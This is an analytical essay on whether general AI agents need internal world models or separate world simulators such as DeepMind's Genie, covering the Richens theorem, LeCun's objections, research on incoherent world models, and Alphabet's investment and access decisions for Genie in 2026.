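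The agent counts as general if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. The agent's training and the design of its network don't matter.

In the proof, an observer recovers the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to find the chance that a shove opens the door, but can't look inside the robot's network. The observer tells the robot to shove the door ten times, returning to room A after each success. The robot must first turn left if it aims to get through at most r times, or right if it aims to get through more than r times. It can't influence how often the door opens, so it should pick the likelier option, and its first turn shows which it picked.

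If a shove works 70 percent of the time, the chance of getting through at most six times is about 35 percent, and at most seven times about 62 percent. A perfect robot therefore turns right for every r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. From that switch alone, the observer can work out that a shove succeeds between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. More shoves would narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the full set of probabilities, which is a world model.

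An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is still limited:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here p is the true probability and p̂ is the observer's estimate. For the door, p is 0.7. If the robot has a δ of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most √(0.42/90), or about 0.07. If the goals only go up to depth 11, the error could be as large as 0.22.

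Testing an agent on long goals reveals a lot about it, even if it is unreliable. If the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), but does so on goals up to depth 1,001, the error is again at most about 0.06. The error matters more for rare events. For something that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the robot with a δ of 0.1 at depth 101 gives an error of up to 0.005, five times the probability itself. It could meet the definition of a general agent without having learned whether the event ever happens, which would be a serious gap in a self-driving car.

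Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, which suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a useful model, at least in very small environments.

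The conclusion fails for agents that optimize only for the next step. To choose between two ways of opening a door, such an agent needs to identify which is likelier to work, but not estimate how likely either is. Planning several steps ahead requires a fuller model.

### Does the model have to make pictures?

The proof doesn't involve images. The observer recovers a set of numbers that describe how one state leads to another, and the states can be as abstract as the goals allow. If the robot's goals involve only rooms, doors and keys, the theorem doesn't require it to know the door's colour. MuZero plays strongly with an abstract model like this, whose hidden states can't be turned back into a picture of the board.

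The theorem also concerns a model inside the agent. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An agent could meet the definition without running a simulation, let alone one that another agent could enter.

They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that this is a reason to build world models explicitly. The first conclusion follows from the theorem, within its assumptions, but the second is weaker. The theorem removes one reason for avoiding explicit models, since developers can't escape the difficulty of learning how the world works by avoiding such models. But if every sufficiently general agent learns a world model however it is trained, developers may be able to get one without designing it.

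### What do the assumptions leave out?

The theorem compares an agent with the best possible one, whereas DeepMind's definition of AGI compares a system with people. On long goals, people may do far worse than the best possible agent. If so, a system that only matched people would have a δ close to 1, and the theorem would put little limit on what it could get wrong. Bets about ten shoves of a door are also not typical of the tasks anyone would use to judge AGI.

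Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reduces the second problem. The original bets combine a huge number of possible sequences, since a robot can get through a door seven times out of ten in many different orders. Cifuentes shows that choices between just two sequences are enough, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row.

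Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, provided that δ is below one half. For the door, 100 shoves would then give an error of at most about 0.07 when δ is 0.1. In this version, though, the agent can do as well as possible after its first move by wandering at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually reach every state. It can even achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes suggests that adding time pressure might make the result false.

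The theorem also assumes that goals refer to the true state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent need not know the underlying world. This applies to an agent in Genie, because a judge scores its success from the generated images. The agent could become very good at producing the right images without learning what underlying state would produce them.

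Finally, the theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment also requires the agent to know what causes what. Suppose the robot's door sticks on days when the floor is damp. The robot can plan around that pattern without knowing whether the damp floor makes the door stick. But if someone mops the floor on a dry day, the robot needs to know this to predict whether the door will stick.

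A modest form of the first claim therefore has good support. An agent that succeeds at long and varied plans must have learned a lot about the effects of its actions. How accurate and complete that knowledge must be for AGI remains open.

### Are unlimited practice worlds necessary?

The Genie team argues that general agents need a separate simulator because they must practise in more worlds than people can build by hand. Parker-Holder told journalists he hoped for a "Move 37 moment" for embodied agents, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3*. Move 37, played by DeepMind's AlphaGo, surprised experts and turned out to be strong.

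AlphaGo trained with the exact rules of Go, so a strategy that won in training would also win in a real game. In Genie, a surprising way to open a door could be a real discovery or an error in the simulator, and the agent would get the same reward for either. Someone would have to try it on a real door to find out which it was. The more original the strategy, the less likely it is that the simulator's training videos showed anything like it.

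The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained raised a similar objection, asking how agents could become fully reliable in worlds with inaccurate physics. According to TechTalks, the Genie 3 leads answered that success in a simulation can't guarantee success in reality, but failure can show that an agent is unreliable. This is a reasonable defence of testing agents in Genie, but it doesn't answer the objection to training them there.

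Even if AGI does need a huge variety of practice, generated video is only one source of it, along with commercial games, physics engines, recordings of people at work, and real robots. Genie would be necessary only if the other sources together fell short, and the Genie team has not estimated how many worlds an AGI would need. The more convincing argument is that generated worlds will become the cheapest way to add variety.

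The simulator also may not need to stay separate from the agent. A simulator good enough to teach an agent about doors must already contain that knowledge. In the Dreamer 4 experiment, learning to predict *Minecraft* video helped the agent at least as much as practising inside the simulator, except in finding diamonds. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a newer family of "world-action models", which learn to predict both what will happen and what to do. If these work well, developers could build the simulator's knowledge directly into the agent.

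### Does AGI include physical work?

Hassabis argues that an AGI will have to understand the physical world and will almost certainly need to plan in pictures. How strongly this supports the need for a simulator depends on what AGI has to do, and DeepMind's own definition does not require physical skill.

| What AGI has to do | Internal world model | Separate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Work through text and software, such as proving theorems or writing programs | Needed, but can be mostly abstract | No good evidence that it is needed |
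| Reason about physical things, such as finding a fault in a machine from photographs | Needed, including some physics | Could help, but learning from video may be enough |
| Do physical work through a robot | Needed, including force and touch | Probably very useful, but not shown to be necessary |

The case for a simulator is strongest for robots. A robot can't drop a million plates to learn how to carry one, and Zhu notes that developers often have no easy way to reset a real-world trial. But a physics engine also lets a robot practice without breaking real plates, so Genie would have to offer something that a physics engine can't, such as convincing cloth, liquids and cluttered kitchens, while getting the important forces right.

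Human learning is evidence that AGI doesn't strictly require a world simulator. LeCun's lecture slides give the example of a teenager who can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and most teenagers learn without a driving simulator. They probably imagine what other cars will do, but that is an internal model. One reply is that evolution and years of moving around prepared the teenager, and that a machine needs some substitute. This makes a simulator more attractive but doesn't show that the substitute has to be one.

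### LeCun's case against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and executive chairman of the startup AMI Labs, agrees with Hassabis that AI needs world models but disagrees about what they should predict. In an April 2026 lecture, he called for AI systems that build *abstract* models of the world (Brown University, 2026). In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with LeCun, Gamble contrasts this approach with systems that predict pixels and geometry, and discusses Genie 3 as a rival.

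He objects to predicting pixels because most of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant. When the robot shoves the door, dust swirls in the light and the shadows shift. A single 720p frame contains about 2.8 million colour values, but the robot mainly needs to detect whether the door opened. A model that has to generate the frame must use some of its capacity to model the dust and shadows.

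LeCun's alternative is to compress each frame and make predictions only about the compressed version. In a simple form, the model learns by reducing

‖ g(f(x_t), a_t) − f(x_{t+1}) ‖²

where x is a frame, a is an action, f is the network that compresses a frame, and g is the network that predicts the next compressed frame. The model never has to turn its prediction back into a picture, so f can leave out the dust. The danger is that f can also leave out everything. If it turns every frame into the same list of numbers, the error is zero and the model has learned nothing, so developers have to add some safeguard against this.

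Genie also works with compressed frames, but it has to keep enough detail to redraw them. Bai and colleagues treat the ability to produce observations as essential to a "true" world model, which must also predict hidden states, respond to actions in real time, and keep a lasting memory. MuZero would fail this test because it can't produce observations. This is a defensible definition of a simulator, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent needs one.

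There are two good replies to LeCun. First, Genie is meant to train other agents, which need visual input, so his objection is stronger against Hassabis's idea of planning in pictures than against the Genie team's idea of training grounds. Second, nobody knows in advance which details will matter. A model that ignores dust may also ignore the loose hinge screw that explains why a door sticks. Generating the full picture preserves more of the details that could matter, but it takes more computation.

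LeCun has founded a company based on his approach, so he is no more neutral than DeepMind. The results of MuZero and the first Dreamer agents still support his view on planning, but they don't show that the same approach will work for a robot in an unfamiliar house.

### Good predictions from a wrong model

Genie's worlds look convincing, but TechRadar objected that this doesn't show that an AI understands the real world. Experiments on simpler systems have found the same kind of gap between convincing output and understanding.

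In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting some complicated junctions more than once. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of starting points and destinations, and nearly all of its turns were legal.

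Its model of the city was much less accurate than this suggests. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward directions should be valid after both. On a test of this, the network scored 0.10 out of 1. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, only 66 percent of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10 percent, only 6 percent were.

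A network trained on random trips did much better. When the researchers replaced half of its turns at random, it still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time, while the network trained on shortest routes produced none. This supports part of the Genie team's case, because the network learned more from varied experience than from efficient experience. But even the better network's directions implied a map with physically impossible streets, and both networks learned without a visual simulator, from routes the researchers had generated from a street map.

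Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then tested physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, training a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas that best described the network's answers made no physical sense, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. They also differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

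The orbit network could continue a path without using the law that produced it. A video generator might likewise draw a falling cup correctly without learning anything that would help it predict how hard the cup will land. Neither study tested video models, so their findings are a reason to examine Genie more closely, not proof that it has the same fault.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) show in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure can be avoided. They gave the network exact coordinates instead of sorting positions into 7,000 bins, and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. The network learned to fit ellipses, much as Johannes Kepler did, when it could use 100 past positions. When it could use only the last two, its internal calculations contained the Newtonian force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999, compared with 0.9 for the longer history).

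The network that fitted ellipses nevertheless made better long-range predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Training a model to predict well may therefore reward learning something other than the underlying law. This could matter for Genie, which needs a long history to remember places, but orbits are too simple to show that a long history harms a video model's physics. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for, and chose a history of two positions because Newton's equations require only two.

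These failures are compatible with the theorem. The Manhattan network was good at one narrow task, but its performance fell sharply when the task changed slightly, so it wasn't a general agent in the theorem's sense. To find out whether a simulator or an agent has a sound model, researchers have to test it on tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Do language models already know enough?

A different objection to simulators is that language models learn a usable world model from text. Text describes huge numbers of actions and their results. Zhu points out that predicting the next word can therefore teach several kinds of knowledge at once. To continue "she dropped the glass and it", a model has to predict a consequence. To continue "the glass was in pieces because she had", it has to infer an action. To continue "the floor was covered in glass, so she", it has to choose what to do next.

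The studies by Vafa's group give reasons to doubt that language models have coherent world models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that gave it complete information. But when it was given two sets of clues that allowed the same seating plans, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. In the 2025 study, three leading language models were given a planet's path and ten of the forces, and mostly did poorly at estimating the rest. That test was small, and it was hard because the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. All of these models are now old, so the results show that a language model can have an incoherent world model but don't establish that current ones do.

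People also rarely write down what everyone can feel or see, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. LeCun, Hassabis and Vinyals agree that text is not enough. But a language model could also learn from video, robot recordings or its own actions, and keep what it learned as internal knowledge, without needing a simulator.

Language models can themselves be world simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a "language world model", which simulates the text-based environments in which language agents work. The agent can use it as a separate simulator, or developers can train one model both to act and to predict. The paper cites the theorem by Richens and colleagues as showing that world models are necessary for general agents, and then argues that developers should build one. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, a problem it shares with Richens and colleagues' own conclusion. But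 the project shows that a developer who wants to simulate office or software work has no obvious need for generated video.

### What does the record of 2026 change?

Progress in mathematics and software is the strongest evidence that AI can do difficult cognitive work without a simulator like Genie. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture concerns the shapes of spaces that nobody can picture, so the result counts especially against the idea that advanced reasoning about space needs generated images.

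AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they are good at long plans as well as short answers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI.

No lab has published evidence that a visual world simulator contributed to any of this. Labs disclose little about how they train their best models, so one may have contributed without being reported. But if Genie had been important to Gemini's skill in mathematics or programming, DeepMind would have had a strong reason to say so.

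Mathematics and programming are also unusually favourable cases. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works, so an agent can practise millions of times and get reliable feedback. The record of 2026 fits the Genie team's view that agents benefit from places to practise, but the most productive ones so far haven't needed visuals. Managing a building site or calming an angry customer has no equivalent of a proof checker, so success at proofs is weaker evidence of how agents would do at those jobs.

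The evidence therefore weakens the claim that AGI, in DeepMind's cognitive sense, requires a separate simulator that generates images. It doesn't refute the claim, because no one has shown that today's methods will cover every cognitive task. Vinyals thought the most important missing ability was continual learning from experience, and it isn't obvious that Genie would supply it.

The claim about internal models is unaffected. An agent that rewrites half a million lines of code has to predict how each change will affect the rest of the program, which requires a kind of world model of the software. If anything, the theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests that an agent with good predictive knowledge would succeed at such long tasks.

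The claim about physical work is also largely unaffected. In his slides, LeCun asks why AI can write code and win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table, and the gap between those abilities has grown more striking in 2026. Generated worlds may help to close it. The claim that they are *required* would be hard to defend if a robot learned to clear tables in unfamiliar houses from video and real practice alone. It would be much stronger if robots trained that way stopped improving, then improved again once they could practise in Genie.

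## What resources has the lab committed?

DeepMind's announcements of Genie 3, Project Genie and Genie 4 give no budget, headcount or share of the lab's computing power for world models. Alphabet's reported spending on data centres and chips covers the whole company. Outsiders have to estimate the commitment from contributor lists, limits on access, acquisitions and executives' remarks about priorities.

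That evidence supports only a rough picture. Dozens of people work on Genie, probably more than in 2025, and Google now gives the models enough computing power to serve some of its paying subscribers. Gemini seems to get far more staff and computing power, but how much more is very uncertain and also depends on how much of the spending on Gemini counts toward world simulation.

### Counting the credits

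Parker-Holder and colleagues listed 12 leads and key contributors to Genie 2. Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed 23 key contributors to Genie 3, and Hadsell and colleagues listed 92 core contributors to Genie 4. By these counts, the group nearly doubled in eight months, then quadrupled in the next fifteen.

The growth looks much smaller when the count includes more of the people in the credits:

| Who counts | Genie 3 | Genie 4 | Growth |
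|---|---|---|---|
| Key or core contributors | 23 | 92 | 4.0 times |
| Also component developers (Genie 3) or partner teams (Genie 4) | 73 | 170 | 2.3 times |
| Everyone named | 135 | 184 | 1.4 times |

None of the rows compares exactly the same kinds of work. For example, the partner teams for Genie 4 include Suz Chambers, whom the Genie 3 credits list separately as a producer of the launch video. The categories on the Genie 4 page also overlap, since Kristian Holsheimer appears as both a core contributor and a member of a partner team. The bottom row avoids classifying people, but it counts someone who gave advice once the same as someone who spent a year on the model.

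The credits also don't show how much time each person spent, so a fourfold increase in contributors may not mean a fourfold increase in labor. If all 23 key contributors to Genie 3 worked on it full time, and the 92 core contributors to Genie 4 spent a quarter of their time on it, both models would have had the equivalent of 23 full-time people. If the 92 also worked full time, labor would have increased fourfold.

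A comparison with Gemini has the same problems on a larger scale. The Gemini 2.5 technical report, which came out within weeks of Genie 3 in the summer of 2025, has more than 3,000 authors. That is about 130 times the number of key contributors named in the Genie 3 announcement, or about 20 times the number of people in its full credits.

The lower figure is probably fairer, because a list of 3,000 authors must include many people with small or indirect roles. Even 20 to 1 is a poor estimate of relative effort, since much of the work on Gemini is product work, such as serving the models to customers.

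The Genie credits omit people too. Parker-Holder and Fruchter name two members of the SIMA team and thank "the rest". The Genie 4 page doesn't identify who built Gemini Omni, although Genie 4 relies on it, and neither list covers Waymo's work on its driving simulator. Counting all these people would make world simulation look much larger, but many of them would have done the same work without Genie.

 

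The January 2025 job listings show what DeepMind intended to build, but they are nearly two years old and the researcher who posted them has left. Holger Mueller, a Constellation Research analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, took them as a sign that Google was prepared to make a "significant investment" in world models. He gave no figure, and the listings don't show whether the jobs were filled.

### What Alphabet's spending can show

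Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the $24.0 billion of a year earlier. Rijo (2026) says in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that most of this went to data centres, servers and chips for AI. Alphabet's spending on property and equipment for the first nine months of the year was $132 billion.

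Alphabet planned to spend more in the fourth quarter. In July, its chief financial officer raised the 2026 capital spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion and still expected a large increase in 2027, according to *Alphabet上调全年资本开支预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Meeting the 2026 forecast would take another $63–73 billion by the end of December.

These totals show that Google can afford to train and run very large world models, but not whether it does. World models could account for 1 percent of the third quarter's spending (about $514 million) or 0.1 percent (about $51 million), and either would be consistent with what Alphabet reported. The total also includes buildings and machines that will serve many purposes over several years.

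World models also compete with customers for computing power, because Google can't rent out or sell the chips it uses to train Genie. By July, Google's cloud business had a backlog of more than $500 billion in orders, according to the headline of 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026). Google also sells its own AI chips, called TPUs, as complete systems, and Rijo reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to revenue growth.

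That choice is becoming more expensive, because Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds the cash its businesses bring in. In the third quarter it was 121 percent of operating cash flow, and Alphabet covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. The company was still very profitable, so the gap doesn't force it to cut research. But managers now have a stronger reason to ask when a project will earn money, and Genie's main sources of revenue are very new.

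### "The highest levels of compute"

The January 2025 listings' promise of "the highest levels of compute" is the strongest public statement about computing power for world simulation, but it is an ambition, with no number of chips, date or model specified. The listings also concerned training on video and multimodal data, so Google could have kept the promise by training a larger Veo or Gemini model.

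The first Genie is the only one of the four whose training can be estimated from published figures, and it was small. A common rule of thumb for transformers is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 10.1 billion × 942 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations

Google rates the TPU v5p at about 459 trillion operations per second. If the 256 chips that Bruce and colleagues used ran at 40 percent of that speed, the final training run would have taken about two weeks, or roughly 86,000 chip-hours. This estimate excludes failed runs and smaller experiments, which can add a great deal.

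Later models almost certainly took more compute. They produce much larger frames and draw on a much longer stretch of earlier frames, and Genie 4 also generates sound. But the announcements of Genie 3 and Genie 4 don't include the numbers needed to repeat the calculation, so nobody outside Google can check whether the lab came close to its "highest levels".

Genie 3 takes compute to run as well as to train. It has to generate 20 to 24 frames a second for each user throughout a session. Agents that practise in Genie need frames at the same rate, and for far more hours than a subscriber does. If an agent made a million three-minute attempts at tasks, it would need 50,000 hours of simulation. At four chips per session, a number chosen only for illustration, that would take 200,000 chip-hours, more than twice the estimate for training the first Genie.

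The Genie team's "unlimited curriculum" therefore depends partly on computing power. Releasing a model to subscribers shows that Google can pay for many short sessions, but not that the lab has set aside the computing power for agents to practise on the scale of such a curriculum.

### Who can use Genie?

On 18 November 2026, Rivas and Kumar announced the release of Genie 4 to eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers. Developers can now use it too, through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, according to Hadsell and colleagues' page. Their access may still be limited, since Gangwar reported in October that it would begin with early-access partners.

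らぼまる reports that subscribers to the cheaper Google AI Pro plan can only join a waiting list. Ultra starts at $100 a month in the US, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). That price also covers Gemini 4 Carbon and its use in Antigravity, Google's coding platform, so it isn't the price of Genie alone.

Limited access is an obvious sign that computing power is scarce, but Google releases Gemini models in stages too:

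| Model | First outside users | First subscribers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | A small group of academics and creators, 5 August 2025 | Ultra subscribers in the US, 29 January 2026 | 177 days |
| Genie 4 | Trusted testers, 27 October 2026 | Eligible Ultra subscribers, 18 November 2026 | 22 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cybersecurity defenders, late October 2026 | Ultra subscribers, 10 November 2026 | About two weeks |

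The wait for Genie 4 was only about a week longer than for Carbon, and far shorter than for Genie 3. The drop from Genie 3 suggests that Google had become more willing to release world models. Some of the difference may be due to Project Genie, since by October 2026 Google already had an app and subscribers for the new model.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the same day that Genie 4 reached subscribers, according to overfeed.news. So Google was willing to support a new world model during a busy period for Gemini, its main product. The timing doesn't show how many people could use Genie 4 at once, and a small number of eligible subscribers would need little computing power.

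Safety is another possible reason for the restrictions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter said the limited preview of Genie 3 was meant to gather feedback and understand the risks. When a16z speedrun asked what it would take to turn the preview into a widely available product, Parker-Holder said there were many things to work on and that developing models responsibly was the most important consideration. The question was about technical obstacles, so his answer doesn't rule out a shortage of chips.

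The time limits are better evidence of scarce computing power than the restrictions on who has access. A safety concern wouldn't naturally lead to a 60-second limit, because a user can generate something harmful in well under that time. A shortage of computing power could explain the limit, and so could a worry that the picture would deteriorate. Rivas and colleagues listed the limit among the prototype's known areas for improvement, without giving a cause in that post.

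Google raised the session limit for Genie 3 to three minutes when it released Genie 4. If nothing else changed, a full-length session would use three times as much computing power, so Google had found more capacity, made the model more efficient, or decided that longer sessions justified using more. Genie 4's limit of around a minute could mean that the new model needs more computing power per second, but the lab also warns that Genie 4's worlds drift more as a session goes on, which could be another reason for the limit. The limits are consistent with a shortage of computing power but don't prove one.

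### Buying and building

Google's clearest acquisition in this area is Common Sense Machines, a startup with about twelve employees. The deal added expertise and brought Tejas Kulkarni back to DeepMind, but it is a small commitment for a company of Alphabet's size.

The chipmaker AMD's $8.2 billion agreement for World Labs in 2026 is on a very different scale. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li founded the startup, which SiliconANGLE named as a competitor to DeepMind in January 2025. The deal shows that another large technology company values this kind of work highly.

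Google could have afforded a similar deal. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spends $8.2 billion on property and equipment about every 15 days. But the price of a company can't be compared directly with a research budget, because it includes what the buyer expects the company's people and technology to earn, and other bidders can push it up.

A lab that builds its own team doesn't have to publish a price like AMD's $8.2 billion. If each of Genie 4's 92 core contributors worked on it full time and cost Google $1 million a year, their pay would total $92 million a year and take about 89 years to reach that amount. Computing power would add to the annual cost, perhaps by a lot. Even so, AMD could spend far more in one announcement without having a larger research effort than DeepMind's.

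Alphabet's investment in Discovery Loop, the research-automation company that Dean left to start, doesn't belong in the total, because Nolan doesn't describe world simulation as the company's main purpose.

### What do the lab's priorities suggest?

In December 2025, Hassabis said on DeepMind's podcast that about half of the lab's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he expected AGI to need both. Scaling means improving existing methods with more data and computing power, and innovation means looking for new ones.

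Hassabis's two halves, scaling and new ideas, don't correspond neatly to Gemini and Genie. In the 2025 listings, the lab proposed to scale up training on video, so much of the world-simulation work would count as scaling. Improving Gemini takes new ideas as well as larger training runs. Hassabis also didn't define "effort". If he meant researchers' time, the lab could still spend nearly all its computing power on scaling, because a new idea is often tested on a small model first.

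His remark is therefore good evidence that the lab's leader wanted to protect exploratory research, but it gives almost no indication of Genie's share of it. It also predates the change of leadership. Hürriyet Daily News lists four responsibilities for Kavukcuoglu, of which two are explicitly about Gemini and none mentions world models.

Kavukcuoglu's responsibility for both Gemini and Genie could hurt Genie if he has to choose between it and a late Gemini release. It could also help, because he can assign Gemini's researchers and computing power to a simulator without negotiating with another division. His responsibilities alone don't show which is happening.

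The most direct statement about extra resources concerns Gemini. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score on its internal capabilities index to more computing power and organisational investment. The Genie 4 page contains no similar statement. This suggests that Argon was a priority, but it doesn't show how large the increase was or whether any of it was diverted from Genie.

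### Does spending on Gemini count?

Some of the investment in Gemini helped world simulation. Argon wrote the plan for Genie 4's robotics demonstration, and Genie 4 relies on Omni and Flash. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, and the original Project Genie app used Gemini and the image model Nano Banana Pro.

A defender of DeepMind could therefore argue that the credits and the size of the Genie group greatly understate the lab's commitment. They could say that much of DeepMind works on world simulation, and that Genie is the part users can explore. Veo strengthens the argument, because the lab counts progress in video generation as progress in world simulation.

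How much this changes the total depends on the accounting. Suppose Google spends 100 units on Omni, 100 on Gemini Flash and 20 on Genie itself:

| Method | Spending on world simulation | Share of the 220 units |
|---|---|---|
| Count only what Google would save by cancelling Genie | 20 | 9% |
| Also count half of the spending on Omni and Flash | 120 | 55% |
| Count everything that Genie uses | 220 | 100% |

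The numbers are invented, but in practice too, the same spending can make world simulation look like either a side project or the whole program.

The first method is the most informative for assessing the Genie team's claim that agents need generated worlds to practise in. Google would build Gemini for its app, search engine and cloud customers even if it had no interest in simulated worlds, so counting all spending on Gemini as a commitment to Genie would greatly overstate that commitment.

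Hassabis wants Gemini itself to understand the physical world, so spending on teaching Omni how water and people move directly serves his goal, whether or not Genie ever uses that work. This makes the shared-investment argument much stronger, but only for the part of Gemini's budget that goes into learning about the physical world. Improvements in areas such as programming may contribute little to that learning.

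Google can sell video generation to filmmakers and advertisers, so Veo's existence doesn't show a commitment to reaching AGI through world models. But if Genie's researchers reuse what Veo has learned, they benefit from the spending on Veo at little extra cost.

Spending on work that only a world simulator needs would be better evidence, because it would be hard to explain as a by-product of Gemini or Veo. A simulator has to respond to a key press within a fraction of a second and keep a room the same when the user returns a minute later, which a video generator for filmmakers doesn't have to do. It also needs recordings of robots that include every movement of the arm, and these aren't necessary for a chatbot. Genie 3 and Genie 4 both respond in real time, so DeepMind has paid for at least some of this work, but it hasn't published what it cost.
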